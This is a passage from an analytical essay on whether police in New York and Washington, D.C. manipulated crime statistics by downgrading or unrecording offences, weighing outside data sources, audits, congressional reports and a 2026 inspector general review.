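| 3 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,600 (14%) |
| 4 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,400 (16%) |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,200 (18%) |

By the fifth year the city can announce an 8.9 percent fall in recorded crime, although nobody is safer. If the police then keep downgrading 18 percent of crimes, recorded crime stops falling. If they go back to downgrading 10 percent, it rises by 9.8 percent.

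In general, the recorded figure R equals the actual figure A multiplied by (1 − d), where d is the share of crimes that the police leave out. Between any two years:

R₂ / R₁ = (A₂ / A₁) × (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁)

When d is the same in both years, the last fraction equals 1 and the trend is right, however large d is.

The formula also shows how hard it would be to fake the whole of New York's decline. *The City that Became Safe* (Zimring, 2011) reports that recorded robbery fell 84 percent between 1990 and 2009. If actual robbery had not fallen at all, the police would have had to hide at least 84 percent of robberies by 2009. If they hid none in 1990 and one in five in 2009, which would be a major scandal, actual robbery would still have fallen 80 percent. Small annual changes are much easier to fake. In the table, downgrading two more felonies in every hundred each year is enough to lower recorded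 crime by more than 2 percent a year.

### Murders, stolen cars and robberies

In an interview for Scientific American's *The City That Became Safe*, Franklin Zimring, a criminologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the police to umpires who also coach one of the teams. He therefore looked for counts of the same crimes from sources outside the police department.

He compared police homicide figures with health department records of deaths. The police figures showed an 82 percent fall in the homicide rate over 19 years, and the two sources agreed almost perfectly each year, with a correlation of .999. Eterno and Silverman object, according to Rutgers, that the medical examiner's office is not independent of NYPD influence. But faking the fall would have required keeping killings out of the death records for two decades, which is far harder than changing a form in a station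 house.

The fall in murder was therefore almost certainly real. But it is weak evidence of a fall in theft, because murder is the hardest crime to relabel. A commander could more easily downgrade a theft, for example by valuing a $1,200 laptop at $900, below the $1,000 threshold for grand larceny.

Car theft is a better test of property crime. Police figures showed a 94 percent fall between 1990 and 2009. Zimring obtained claims data from two insurance industry bureaus, and the more complete set also indicated a very large fall, of just over 90 percent. For every 100 cars stolen in 1990, the police figures imply 6 in 2009 and the insurance claims imply nearly 10. The police figure for 2009 is therefore a little over a third lower than the claims suggest. Downgrading could explain some of this gap, but so could a change in the share of owners who insured their cars against theft.

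Owners usually report a stolen car because they need a police report to make an insurance claim, as Gotham Gazette (2004) pointed out. This makes the police count unusually complete, but the insurance count less independent of it. If an officer discourages an owner from filing a report, the theft may be missing from both counts. Eterno and Silverman say this has happened since 1999, when the police began questioning owners at length and requiring them to return to the scene. Some owners probably gave up, but a car is expensive enough that many would persist, as the retired traffic agent in the 81st Precinct did.

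Zimring had no outside count of robberies, so he used killings committed during robberies. If the police had been hiding more and more robberies, these killings should have fallen less than recorded robberies, since killings are hard to hide. They fell more, which supports the recorded decline, although fewer armed robbers or better emergency care would also have reduced deaths per robbery.

All these comparisons cover roughly 1990 to 2009, and crime fell faster in the 1990s than afterwards. The retired officers' answers suggested that manipulation became more common after 2001. Comparing the first and last years could easily miss a distortion that began halfway through, because the large early fall would make up most of the total change.

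### Asking victims directly

The National Crime Victimization Survey, a yearly survey of households, is independent of the police, unlike insurance claims. A robbery victim whom an officer turned away can still tell an interviewer about the crime. Smith and Purtell cite a 2003 study by Justice Department researchers Patrick Langan and Matthew Durose, who found that the survey and New York's police figures were generally highly correlated, and that the correlation became stronger after Compstat began.

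This is good evidence that the two counts moved in the same direction, but correlation is a poor test for a growing bias. Suppose that over five years actual crime goes 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, while recorded crime goes 100, 85, 70, 55, 40. The correlation is 1, yet recorded crime has fallen by 60 percent and actual crime by only 40 percent. To detect downgrading, one has to compare the sizes of the two falls.

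Comparing police figures with the survey is difficult for one city, because the survey finds few victims of violence there in any given year. In *Justice at a Crossroads in New York City*, Xie, Chauhan and colleagues used the survey to study the city from 1996 to 2022 and had to average three years at a time. A gap of a few percent between the survey and police figures could therefore be due to chance.

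The survey can also reveal bias that has nothing to do with police misconduct. Min Xie's *Area Differences and Time Trends in Crime Reporting* (2014) found that between 1979 and 2004 victims' willingness to report crime grew less in the New York area than in other metropolitan areas. Police in those other areas therefore heard about a growing share of crimes, which made the fall in crime there look smaller than it was. Xie concluded that New York's lead over other areas in reducing non-lethal violence may have been smaller than police figures indicate. Victims in New York also became much less likely to believe that the police would not help, so distrust of the police does not seem to explain the difference.

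### Assault victims in hospital

Eterno and Silverman's main outside evidence comes from hospitals. The city's health department began tracking hospital admissions for assault in 1993 and added emergency room visits in 1997. The results depend heavily on which years and patients one compares.

| Period | Hospital figures | Police figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1993–2002 | Admissions for assault down 45.3% | Assaults down 45.3% |
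| 1997–2002 | Admissions and emergency room visits up 19% | Serious assaults down 24% |
| 1999–2006 | Emergency room visits up 90%; admissions up 15% | Felony assaults down 33% (from 1998) |

Michael Farrell, a deputy police commissioner, pointed to the identical falls in the first row and accused the Voice of choosing its years selectively. The Village Voice's *These Stats Are a Crime* replied that the match hid a change partway through. In 1995, for example, recorded assaults fell 14 percent and admissions fell 15 percent. But admissions stopped falling around 1999, while recorded assaults kept falling. The Voice thought this fitted the police unions' account that the early declines were real and a "fudge factor" came later.

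Emergency room visits nearly doubled, from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, but this is weaker evidence than the less dramatic change in admissions. The police recorded 19,173 felony assaults in 2006, so many of the patients were probably victims of misdemeanours or had not gone to the police. In *Assault Statistics of Hospitals and City Police Seem to Differ* (Rivera, 2010), health officials said that part of the rise might come from better reporting by hospitals. Farrell added that the hospital numbers were estimates from a survey, that about half of assaults go unreported, and that most victims decline hospital treatment.

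Eterno objected that nobody goes to an emergency room for a Band-Aid. The critics also stress the figures for weapons, because an assault with a gun or knife is almost always a felony. According to Silverman and Eterno, emergency room visits for firearm assaults rose from 224 in 1999 to 514 in 2006. But 224 is far too low to include everyone shot in New York in 1999. The lowest number of shooting victims the NYPD has recorded in the first eleven months of any year is 706, in 2026, and the police have no reason to exaggerate that number. Either hospitals failed to count most shooting victims in 1999, or the figure excluded victims who were admitted. In either case, the count could have more than doubled without any rise in shootings. A real doubling of serious assaults would probably also have produced more murders, but the city had fewer in 2006 than in 1999.

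The admissions figures deserve more weight, because the health department had been collecting them since 1993 and they closely tracked the police figures at first. They suggest that serious assaults stopped falling around 1999, or fell much more slowly than the police reported. They can't show how much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from downgrading, and how much from changes in which patients hospitals admitted or how hospitals recorded the cause of an injury.

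### Felonies and the lesser offences beside them

Another test uses the police's own figures. If officers relabel burglaries as trespasses, burglary should fall and trespass should rise, or at least fall more slowly. Outsiders could not check this for most of the 2000s, because the NYPD stopped publishing its misdemeanour figures after 2002 and released them again only after The New York Times sued in 2010.

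Eterno and Silverman compared changes in serious crimes with changes in related lesser offences from 2000 to 2009. Burglary fell 41 percent while criminal trespass rose 70.7 percent. Rape fell 38 percent but misdemeanour sex crimes only 5 percent, and felony assault fell 42 percent but misdemeanour assault only 9 percent. They argued that the two offences in each pair should have moved roughly together and that the gaps were signs of manipulation.

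The burglary comparison is the most striking of these, but also the easiest to explain without downgrading. The police record many trespasses only because an officer stops someone, and by 2009 they were making more than half a million street stops and about 200,000 misdemeanour arrests a year. More patrols in apartment buildings would raise the number of recorded trespasses even if officers classified every burglary correctly. Farrell similarly argued that mandatory-arrest laws for domestic violence had probably brought more minor assaults into the records.

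Felony assaults fell 42 percent and misdemeanour assaults fell 9 percent, so the total number of recorded assaults fell by at least 9 percent. Relabelling felony assaults as misdemeanour assaults cannot have caused that fall, because it leaves the total unchanged. But officers could have reduced the total by not taking reports or by recording an assault as harassment, which the president of the sergeants' union said his members had witnessed.

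The timing of the changes in assault figures fits poorly with the critics' account. From 2003 to 2009, serious assaults fell 12 percent and lesser ones 2 percent, according to Commonweal, which noted that the gap between the two was growing more slowly than before. If manipulation had become much worse after 2001, as the retired officers' answers suggest, one would expect the gap to have grown faster. But the department had changed the format of its figures, so a precise comparison with the earlier years is impossible.

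### The defence of Compstat, and the critics' reply

Heather Mac Donald gave the fullest defence of Compstat after newspapers covered the first survey of retired commanders. She writes for City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Her main argument is that Compstat cannot work without accurate data. A police chief who sends officers wherever the map shows crime will send them to the wrong places if the map is false. Before 1994, senior officers received crime figures six months late and did nothing with them.

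This gives a commissioner good reason to want honest figures, but a precinct commander may have more to gain from a low crime count than from an accurate map. Mac Donald answers that audits keep commanders honest. The department checked 29,277 reports in 1999 and 47,510 in 2009, and the share it found misclassified fell from 4.4 percent in 2000 to 1.5 percent in 2009. If most of those errors were downgrades, the police were leaving out a smaller share of felonies at the end of the decade, so their figures would have understated the fall in crime. But the audits missed most crimes for which nobody had filed a report, so the total share left out could have grown while the error rate fell.

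Mac Donald also thought the decline was too large to come from a few relabelled thefts. A retired officer told her that hiding crime on that scale would need a conspiracy from patrol officers up to commanders, among people who "can't agree on lunch orders." That is a strong argument that the decline wasn't wholly invented, and Eterno and Silverman don't claim it was. But smaller distortions don't require a conspiracy. In the 81st Precinct, heavy scrutiny of every serious crime was enough to make officers record serious crimes as lesser ones.

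She also pointed out that misdemeanours had fallen along with felonies, and argued that systematic downgrading should have made them rise. That would be true only if actual crime had stayed level. When crime is falling, downgrading can make misdemeanours fall more slowly than felonies, and misdemeanour assaults did fall more slowly than felony assaults. Her examples from daily life, such as new residents moving into once violent neighbourhoods and "No radio" signs disappearing from parked cars, are good evidence of a large decline but too imprecise to reveal a distortion of several percent.

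After William Bratton replaced Raymond Kelly as commissioner, Mac Donald argued in City Journal (2014) that if Kelly's commanders had faked much of the decline, crime should have levelled off or risen once the pressure eased. Instead, she wrote, felonies were down another 4 percent that year. This would be persuasive if downgrading had ended with Kelly. But if it continued at the same rate, then by the formula above, a real fall of 4 percent in 2014 would appear as 4 percent, whether or not the falls under Kelly had been exaggerated. Mac Donald considered that Bratton's department might be continuing the practice, but she treated the critics' failure to accuse it as a reason for doubt.

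The critics reply that outsiders have never had enough access to settle the question. In 2005 Mark Pomerantz, a former federal prosecutor who chaired a mayoral commission on police corruption, tried to examine the department's crime records. The department refused, arguing that falsifying statistics was not corruption. Mayor Bloomberg did not overrule it, and Pomerantz resigned. Zimring accepts that every police force he knows downgrades some crimes, but considers the distortion in New York too small to discredit the figures. The death records and insurance claims support him on the 20-year decline, but they provide much less evidence about assaults and thefts after 2000, where the critics' case is strongest.

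### Revisions and record lows in 2026

New York's published figures can also mislead when nobody has manipulated them. In an analysis for Vital City, John Hall found that the NYPD later raised all 95 of its monthly totals for major crime between 2018 and November 2025, by an average of 2.7 percent. The changes come from reclassification and vary by offence. Late reports from victims don't cause them, because the department counts a crime in the month when someone reports it.

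| Offence | Average revision | A common reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | +13.5% | A wounded victim dies, or the medical examiner settles the cause of death |
| Burglary | +5.0% | Police learn that a store had already banned the shoplifter |
| Felony assault | +4.4% | Medical records reveal a serious injury |
| Grand larceny | +2.2% | Evidence that the thief used a stolen card arrives later |
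| Car theft | −1.0% | The city had towed the car, or the owner forgot where it was |

Most of these changes reflect new facts, and whether they raise or lower the count depends on the crime. Car theft counts tend to fall because some missing cars turn out not to have been stolen, while murder counts tend to rise because some shooting victims die later. Manipulation means choosing a label that the known facts do not support.

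The department compares a new month's first count with the previous year's revised one, which distorts murder figures and larger crime totals as well as subway crime. In January 2025 the NYPD announced 25 murders, down 24.1 percent from 33 a year earlier. It later raised the count from 25 to 30, which reduced the fall to 9 percent. *Crime is mostly down in NYC* (Lane, 2026) reports that a 3.4 percent decline in crime for April to June 2025 shrank to 0.5 percent after the department added more than 900 crimes to its figures.

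The revisions have also been getting larger. They averaged between 1.9 and 2.7 percent under the five previous commissioners and 4.7 percent under Jessica Tisch, who took over in late 2024. Stricter auditing could explain the increase, and so could more downgrading by officers. Officers downgraded reports in at least one district. In March 2025 the department removed Captain Steven Hyland from command of a subway district in Queens after an internal audit found that he had allegedly told subordinates to forge signatures and reclassify genuine complaints. The department confirmed that a "handful" of reports had been intentionally misclassified but said they had little effect on the district's totals. Revision rates for each precinct would help separate the two explanations, since stricter auditing should raise them almost everywhere and a dishonest commander would raise them in one precinct.

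On 3 December 2026 the NYPD (2026) announced that major crime in the first eleven months of the year was down 6.2 percent, from 112,662 to 105,659. Even if later revisions added 4.5 percent to the whole 2026 total, crime would still be down 2 percent, and the true revision should be smaller because the department has already updated many of the earlier months. The announced fall of 7.9 percent for November is less settled, and a 4.5 percent revision would reduce it to 3.7 percent. Felony assault was already up 1.1 percent for the year, and revisions will probably raise that figure.

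The department also reported record lows of 253 murders and 584 shooting incidents. The previous low for murders in the same months was 264, in 2017, so a dozen late deaths or reclassifications would erase the new record. The shooting record is more secure, because it beat the previous low by 69 and shooting incidents were the only figure in Lane's comparison that the department had not revised. Murder also fell nationally, by 11 percent in 2023 and 15 percent in 2024, according to Vital City's *New York City's Crime Puzzle*. New York's commanders have no control over other cities' records, so the national decline makes it more likely that the city's low murder count is real. It also makes it harder to credit New York's police with all of the improvement.

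## Washington, D.C.: offences moved out of the published categories

The police in Washington, D.C., have faced two major disputes over their crime figures. Around 1970, officers appear to have kept many thefts out of the headline total by valuing the stolen goods at just under $50. In the 2020s, investigators found that officers had recorded crimes as offences that the department leaves out of its daily public report, which they could do without misstating a value.

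### Thefts valued at $49

As a presidential candidate in 1968, Richard Nixon proposed using Washington as a "national laboratory" for fighting crime. Presidents have little control over policing in most cities, but the federal government ran the capital at the time. The city's force, the Metropolitan Police Department (MPD), grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 in September 1970. Jerry Wilson became its chief in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime in their areas. In 1972 he told reporters he had never doubted that he would probably lose his own job if crime did not fall.

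Index crime fell from 30,999 offences in the first half of 1970 to 25,876 in the first half of 1971, a drop of 17 percent. A theft counted towards the FBI's Index only if the goods were worth at least $50. In August 1971, Patrick Collins of the Washington Daily News reported on thefts that officers had valued at roughly $49. In some cases, insurers had paid the victim several hundred dollars more than that.

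The police replied that it is hard to value property that is no longer there, and that officers had always made mistakes. In *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, David Seidman and Michael Couzens therefore tested whether undervaluing had increased. They compared the number of thefts valued above $50 with the number valued below it. Inflation should push a growing share of thefts above $50, because the same goods cost more each year. The share did rise in other large cities, and it rose in Washington until 1969, but it dropped sharply there in 1970.

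The relationship between monthly thefts above and below the line weakened at about the time Wilson took over. Before his appointment, a month with 100 more thefts above the line tended to have about 124 more below it. Afterwards it tended to have only 31 more, a link too weak to distinguish from chance. A statistical test strongly rejected the hypothesis that the relationship was unchanged. Errors in neighbouring months were correlated, which can make such a test overstate the evidence, but the change is also obvious on a graph.

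The police offered an innocent explanation. Stations had often logged petty thefts, especially those of $5 or less, in a complaint book used for dog bites and other minor matters. Wilson ordered an end to these books in November 1969, so small thefts that had never reached the official figures were now counted. Seidman and Couzens tested this explanation by removing all thefts of less than $5. The pattern remained, although the change may have come a little later. The test weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the books may have held some thefts worth more than $5.

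Burglary was harder to test. Recorded burglaries continued to rise and fall with the more expensive thefts, so Seidman and Couzens inferred that officers were downgrading more burglaries too. A real fall in both crimes could have produced much the same pattern. They concluded that their method could not show whether officers were downgrading robberies.

Wilson announced an outside audit in October 1971, after a meeting with Nixon. The accounting firm Ernst & Ernst sampled 440 thefts that police had valued between $35 and $65. It found errors in 74 of the valuations. Of these, 64 made the theft look less serious and 9 made it look more serious. The table shows the share of sampled thefts below the $50 line, before and after correction.

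| Year to 30 June | As police recorded them | After the auditors' corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 41% | 32% |
| 1971 | 54% | 48% |
| 1972 | 64% | 43% |

Honest mistakes should have fallen more evenly on both sides of the line. The steady rise in the recorded share also disappears after correction, though the increase between the first two years does not. The auditors found the most errors in the last year, when reports began to include the victim's valuation as well as the officer's, so they may have missed errors in the earlier years. Their sample started in July 1969, only a month before Wilson became chief, so it could show that undervaluing was common under him, but not that it had increased.

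Undervaluing stolen goods probably did not produce the whole decline in crime. Thefts of $50 or more accounted for 31 percent of the fall in index crime between the first halves of 1970 and 1971. Recorded car thefts, which the Index counted regardless of value, fell by 21 percent over the same period. Seidman and Couzens concluded only that downgrading explained at least part of the fall, which is more cautious than Donald Campbell's later summary of their study.

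Seidman and Couzens also looked for the same pattern in 29 other cities and found it in Baltimore, Atlanta, Chicago, Cleveland, Oakland and Seattle. In Baltimore, patrolmen had told a newspaper that their commanders ordered them to downgrade reports. Seidman and Couzens had no such evidence for the other five cities, and knew too little about local police practice to explain the pattern.

### The nine categories and the federal takeover

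The MPD now publishes a daily crime report covering nine categories: homicide, sex abuse, assault with a dangerous weapon, robbery, burglary, theft from a vehicle, theft of a vehicle, other theft, and arson. *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff, describes these as felony categories. Other offences, such as simple assault and unlawful entry, stay in police records but do not appear in the daily report. As in New York, the police count only the most serious offence in each incident.

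The FBI's figures for the city differ from the MPD's because they use FBI definitions, include dozens more offences, and count victims instead of incidents. For example, an assault with pepper spray may be a simple assault under D.C. law but an aggravated assault for the FBI. The MPD listed 126 homicides for 2025 and the FBI listed 116. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General considered both numbers correct under their own rules (*The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*, 2026). A gap between the two sets of figures is therefore not by itself a sign of manipulation.

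Violent crime in Washington rose sharply in 2023 and then fell. By 2025 the city had a reputation as a national model, after the police reported that violent crime had dropped by nearly a third, according to SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy*. The police had been accused of downgrading before, including in two lawsuits by former officers (The Washington Times, 2025). In 2025 the Metropolitan Police Department (MPD) suspended Michael Pulliam, the commander of its 3rd District, over allegations that he changed crime statistics.

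In August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency, took temporary control of the MPD and sent in the National Guard. He repeatedly cited Pulliam's suspension as a justification. The House Oversight Committee and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, Jeanine Pirro, both opened investigations that month. From the start, the accuracy of the crime figures was part of a dispute over who should run the city's police.

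### A new offence between two old ones

The House committee interviewed eight district commanders in October and November 2025, including the suspended one. Its staff published extracts that identified the commanders only by the letters A to H, to protect them from retaliation.

Commander A described a shooting in which the bullets hit nobody. He considered it an assault with a dangerous weapon, one of the nine published offences, and briefed his superior. The superior called an executive assistant chief, then rang back and said it sounded like endangerment with a firearm. Commander A asked whether this was a question or an instruction. The superior replied that the executive assistant chief had said it was endangerment with a firearm. The shooting was classified as that offence, which the daily report does not include.

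Endangerment with a firearm, a recent addition to D.C. law, covers recklessly firing a gun without hitting anyone. According to the House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff's *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), such offences increased the penalties for conduct that might otherwise have brought a lesser charge. Commander D thought most of these cases would previously have been unlawful discharge of a weapon, a less serious offence that the daily report also left out.

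The new offence could therefore include cases that would once have been unlawful discharge and cases that would once have been assault with a dangerous weapon. The change gave the former a heavier penalty without affecting the published figures, but it removed the latter from those figures. The number of endangerment cases does not show how many were of each kind. To find out, someone would have to read the reports and decide whether the facts supported an assault.

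The new law had a sensible purpose and did not require anyone to hide crime, but it gave officers a more defensible alternative to the published offence. Recording shots fired at a person as unlawful discharge would have looked lenient, whereas endangerment with a firearm is a serious charge. The MPD could have added endangerment to the daily report. Commander A said the department could publish such offences as violent crimes, but thought nobody wanted to be in charge when the numbers looked worse.

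Commanders and investigators described three other substitutions. The table sets out the legal distinction behind each one.

| Published offence | Unpublished label | What separates them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assault with a dangerous weapon | Endangerment with a firearm | Whether the shooter was attacking or threatening someone, or was only reckless |
| Assault with a dangerous weapon | Felony assault | Whether the attacker used a weapon |
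| Burglary | Unlawful entry, with a separate theft | Whether the intruder meant to commit a crime inside |
| Theft | Taking property without right | Whether the taker meant to steal |

Commander B had noticed that some burglary calls were later recorded as an unlawful entry and a theft. In his example, a resident came home to find the door open and the television missing. Both lesser labels are technically true, but the proper charge is burglary. Theft is also a published category, so splitting the case this way might only lower the burglary count and raise the theft count, leaving the total for the nine categories unchanged. The case would be missing from the daily report only if the officer also gave the theft an unpublished label, or if the intruder took nothing.

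Commander B also agreed that using felony assault more often could lower the count of assaults with a dangerous weapon. Commander C disagreed, saying that felony assault had never covered weapons and that it filled a gap for victims whose injuries were serious but fell short of an aggravated assault. This accurately describes how officers should use the offence, but an officer could still misuse it by leaving the weapon out of the report.

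### Two accounts of the same interviews

Republican staff published their report on 14 December 2025, six days after the police chief, Pamela Smith, announced her resignation. They concluded that Smith had cared more about lowering the published figures than about lowering crime. Earlier chiefs had held a crime briefing once a week. Under Smith, commanders answered for crime in their districts five times a week, twice in person and three times by video. Commander E told the committee that after a series of 13 robberies, Smith called him to the front and asked how he could have let them happen.

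Commanders also had to alert their superiors to any crime that would affect the published figures before anyone classified it in the records system. Commander A said no previous chief had required this. The rule might catch mistakes early, but it also gave headquarters a chance to influence the classification before the system held an original version that an auditor could compare with the final one. Commander E said a rise in a published crime upset the chief more than a rise in an unpublished one.

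Several commanders linked bad news to transfers. Commander B described a colleague who could not explain why Smith had only just heard about a school fight. Smith said she would rather he made something up, and the next day he was moved to a job supervising dispatchers. The fight had nothing to do with downgrading, but other commanders could see what happened to someone who displeased the chief.

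Five days later, the committee's Democratic staff published different extracts from the same interviews. All eight commanders had testified that crime had fallen since 2023, including Commander A, who gave some of the most damaging testimony. Commander D said he had not been pressured to change classifications, and Commander F denied any indirect pressure to use the newer offences more often. Several described innocent reasons for changing a classification, such as video that contradicted a victim's first account.

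Some commanders added that they needed accurate figures to decide where to send officers. Commander B said that if he hid crimes, the chief would rightly move resources out of his district. But a low count may also help a commander keep the post, which weakens this argument and Heather Mac Donald's similar one about New York.

Both reports overstate their evidence. The Democratic staff wrote that commanders consistently denied feeling pressure to use less serious classifications, yet Commander A had told the committee there was "always pressure" to use offences that are not publicly reported. The Republican staff wrote that commanders had on numerous occasions received instructions to downgrade offences, but their report describes only one occasion in detail. The committee had not released the full transcripts when the Democrats published, so outsiders could not check either report's selection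 of testimony.

Much of the testimony can be true at once, because crime can fall while commanders relabel some of what remains, and pressure may be greater in one district than in another. The Democratic staff also cited emergency room visits, gunshot detectors, residents' experiences and the FBI's figures as evidence of a real decline. The FBI's figures should be less affected by a change of D.C. label, but they are largely based on the MPD's own reports and would miss a crime that no officer wrote up.

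### The prosecutors and the internal investigation

Pirro announced the result of the federal investigation on 15 December 2025. Her office had reviewed nearly 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses, according to Fox News. She said a significant number of reports were misclassified in ways that made crime look lower than it was, but that the conduct "does not rise to the level of a criminal charge."

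FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'* described a leaked draft of the federal report, dated 10 December. The draft described a "culture of coercive fear" under Smith, but also cited witnesses who said that officers had purposely downgraded crimes for years before she became chief. If officers continued to do so at the same rate under Smith, downgrading would not have exaggerated the fall after 2023.

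The draft gave little support to the claim about shootings. According to the Democratic staff, it identified only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. It also identified ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. These numbers come from a draft, as reported by one party to the dispute, but they suggest that police wrongly recorded few assaults as the new firearm offence.

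The MPD's internal affairs investigators found much larger numbers of relabelled thefts. Their 554-page report, finished in the spring of 2026, linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data. Captain George Donigian had changed 360 theft reports to taking property without right, according to The Washington Times (2026). He admitted improperly downgrading crimes and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff" at the briefings. Tatjana Savoy, commander of the 2nd District, was accused of changing 390 thefts in the same way, according to the Washington Examiner's *MPD removes top officials in department restructuring*. The two counts may include some of the same reports, so adding them could overstate the total.

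As in New York, police had far more opportunities to downgrade thefts than shootings. Whether someone stole an item or took it without permission depends on what they intended, and an officer who has not found that person can only guess. Congress had argued mainly about guns and assaults, but the largest numbers in the internal investigation were for thefts.

The investigators also found that Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences, which he said he did for accuracy. Commanders are supposed to correct mistakes, and the number of changes does not show how many were wrong, so his defence needs checking case by case. It would be more telling if most of the changes had lowered the published total, particularly if commanders elsewhere had moved similar cases in both directions.

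In the 7th District, investigators found that police often misclassified burglaries and assaults with a dangerous weapon. Lieutenant Matthew Mahl told them that everyone knew the district was "cooking the books" under its former commander, LaShay Makal, and that downgrading explained its fall in crime. The investigators' findings support his claim that downgrading took place, but one officer's opinion cannot establish that it explained the whole fall.

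Smith did not speak to the investigators. They concluded that her treatment of subordinates had a "drastic and negative effect" on the department, but they did not find that she personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. Smith has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics. As in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, fear of the next meeting may have been enough to make subordinates misclassify crimes without an order.

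Thirteen officials faced dismissal, including Makal and Savoy. The department did not release the investigation, citing its policy on disciplinary records, and the disciplinary proceedings were still under way on 28 July 2026. The accused officers may still defend some of their changes successfully. Mayor Muriel Bowser defended Smith in December, but in May she suggested that officials would reassess all the crime data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Muriel Bowser promises changes to MPD's crime data release process* (2026).

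By mid-May 2026, recorded killings were down 36 percent for the year and robberies were down 26 percent, but assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 37 percent. More honest recording could explain part of that rise, because the MPD had introduced compulsory training on classification in February. To explain all of it, the police would have had to leave out at least 27 percent of these assaults in early 2025. That is unlikely given the small number of misclassified assaults that the Democratic staff cited from the draft federal report, so some of the increase was probably real.

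### An inspection of the controls

On 22 December 2025, Bowser asked the D.C. inspector general to examine the allegations, hoping for a less biased view than those of Congress and the Justice Department. Because others were already investigating individual cases, the inspector general's office examined how the department prevented and detected errors. Its inspectors interviewed 30 people, rode with patrol officers and studied records from 2015 to 2025. In July 2026 they reported a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls over crime reporting.

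The inspectors did not test whether the published figures were accurate. *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (WTOP News, 2026) described their report as finding no evidence of intentional manipulation. That does not clear the department, because the inspectors had not set out to decide whether particular officers meant to mislead anyone. Some staff they interviewed described supervisors influencing classifications to fit the crime trends those supervisors wanted.

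The department once had an independent Staff Review Unit, where civilians and officers on limited duty compared each report's classification with the written account of the incident. The reviewers worked outside the patrol chain of command and were not accountable for crime in any district, so low crime figures did not help their careers. They could send a report back for correction, and a coordinator in the unit had the final say in disputes.

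The MPD disbanded its Staff Review Unit around 2013, while changing to a new records system, and never replaced it. The remaining reviewers concentrated on meeting federal reporting rules. District commanders and their supervisors had to check local classifications, though they were short of time and were also accountable for the figures. Orders from 2003 and 2012 still assigned duties to the unit more than a decade after it had closed.

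Finding mistakes then depended partly on luck. In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to record three calls under one case number because the supervisor believed they were about the same event. The dispatcher questioned this, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries close together. Staff corrected the records and told the inspectors that such cases were uncommon. But the department did not track classification errors across its districts, so it could not reliably tell how uncommon they were.

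The records system, Mark43, allowed authorised users to change an approved report, including the offence, without a second approval. It did not notify the officer who had written the report or that officer's supervisor. Staff legitimately needed to correct details for the FBI, but an officer could also record a burglary, have a supervisor approve the report, and never learn that someone had later changed the offence to unlawful entry.

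Mark43 kept logs of who opened and edited each report, but nobody had the job of reading them routinely. Such logs can help investigators reconstruct changes after a complaint, but they do little to deter someone who knows that nobody checks them. The department also had not documented which permissions each role should have, so staff could not easily tell whether a colleague's access was appropriate.

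The system also let officers submit reports with no written account. This makes downgrading harder to detect, because a reviewer who has only the offence label and a few boxes cannot tell whether the label fits the facts. The inspectors examined 107 reports that supervisors had rejected and found that 66 had missing or inadequate information. In 13 cases the supervisor had given no reason for the rejection. The sample contains only rejected reports, so it cannot show how many bad reports supervisors approved.

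The department's Risk Management Division had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting, even after outside investigations began. Staff also said they had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously. An officer who noticed a suspicious change might therefore have had to report it to the people responsible.

The MPD agreed with all five of the inspector general's recommendations. It planned a new Data Quality and Compliance Branch to audit reports, which would start its first checks in August 2026 and be fully operational by the new year. In April it had removed unnecessary user accounts and restricted some permissions, but it was still waiting for the software company's advice on a permanent solution. The branch will be independent of the patrol districts, which should protect reviewers from a district commander who wants a lower figure. But it will sit within the chief's executive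 office, so reviewers will have less protection if the pressure comes from the chief, as commanders said it had under Smith.

The department rejected the part of the first recommendation that called for comparing emergency calls with crime reports. It argued that operators use broad categories, have no training in D.C. criminal law, and hear only a brief account by telephone. Officers at the scene will often reach a different conclusion, so the department thought the comparison would be neither practical nor useful.

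The inspector general replied that a difference between the two labels is not necessarily an error. The comparison was also meant to find calls that had produced no report and cases where police had recorded several crimes as one, like the three burglaries in August 2025. English inspectors use a similar method to look for unrecorded crimes. The department's objection is a good reason not to score officers on how often they agree with the operator, but it does not address missing reports.

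The same problem had come up in the earlier dispute. According to Seidman and Couzens, The Washington Post found in 1972 that the city's police had filed no written report on almost 40 percent of calls about major crimes. Ernst & Ernst's tests suggested that few of these calls involved crimes the police should have recorded. The inspector general has asked the department to reconsider a periodic comparison, which would show whether that is true today.

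## England and Wales: crimes reported but not recorded

Inspectors in England and Wales have compared what people told the police with what the police recorded, a comparison that Washington's police refused to make. In 2014 the inspectors found that officers had failed to record about one in five of the crimes reported to them. Only about 4 percent of the crimes that officers did record were in the wrong category, so under-recording was a much bigger problem than downgrading.

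### The test for recording a crime

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, issues the Home Office Counting Rules to all 43 local forces. The rules cover whether to record an incident as a crime, how soon, in which category, and how many crimes to count. They took their current form in 1998, but forces applied them unevenly. A review of 11 forces in 2000 found they had correctly recorded between 55 and 85 percent of the crimes they should have. The Home Office and the chief officers' association then wrote the National Crime Recording Standard, which took effect in 2002.

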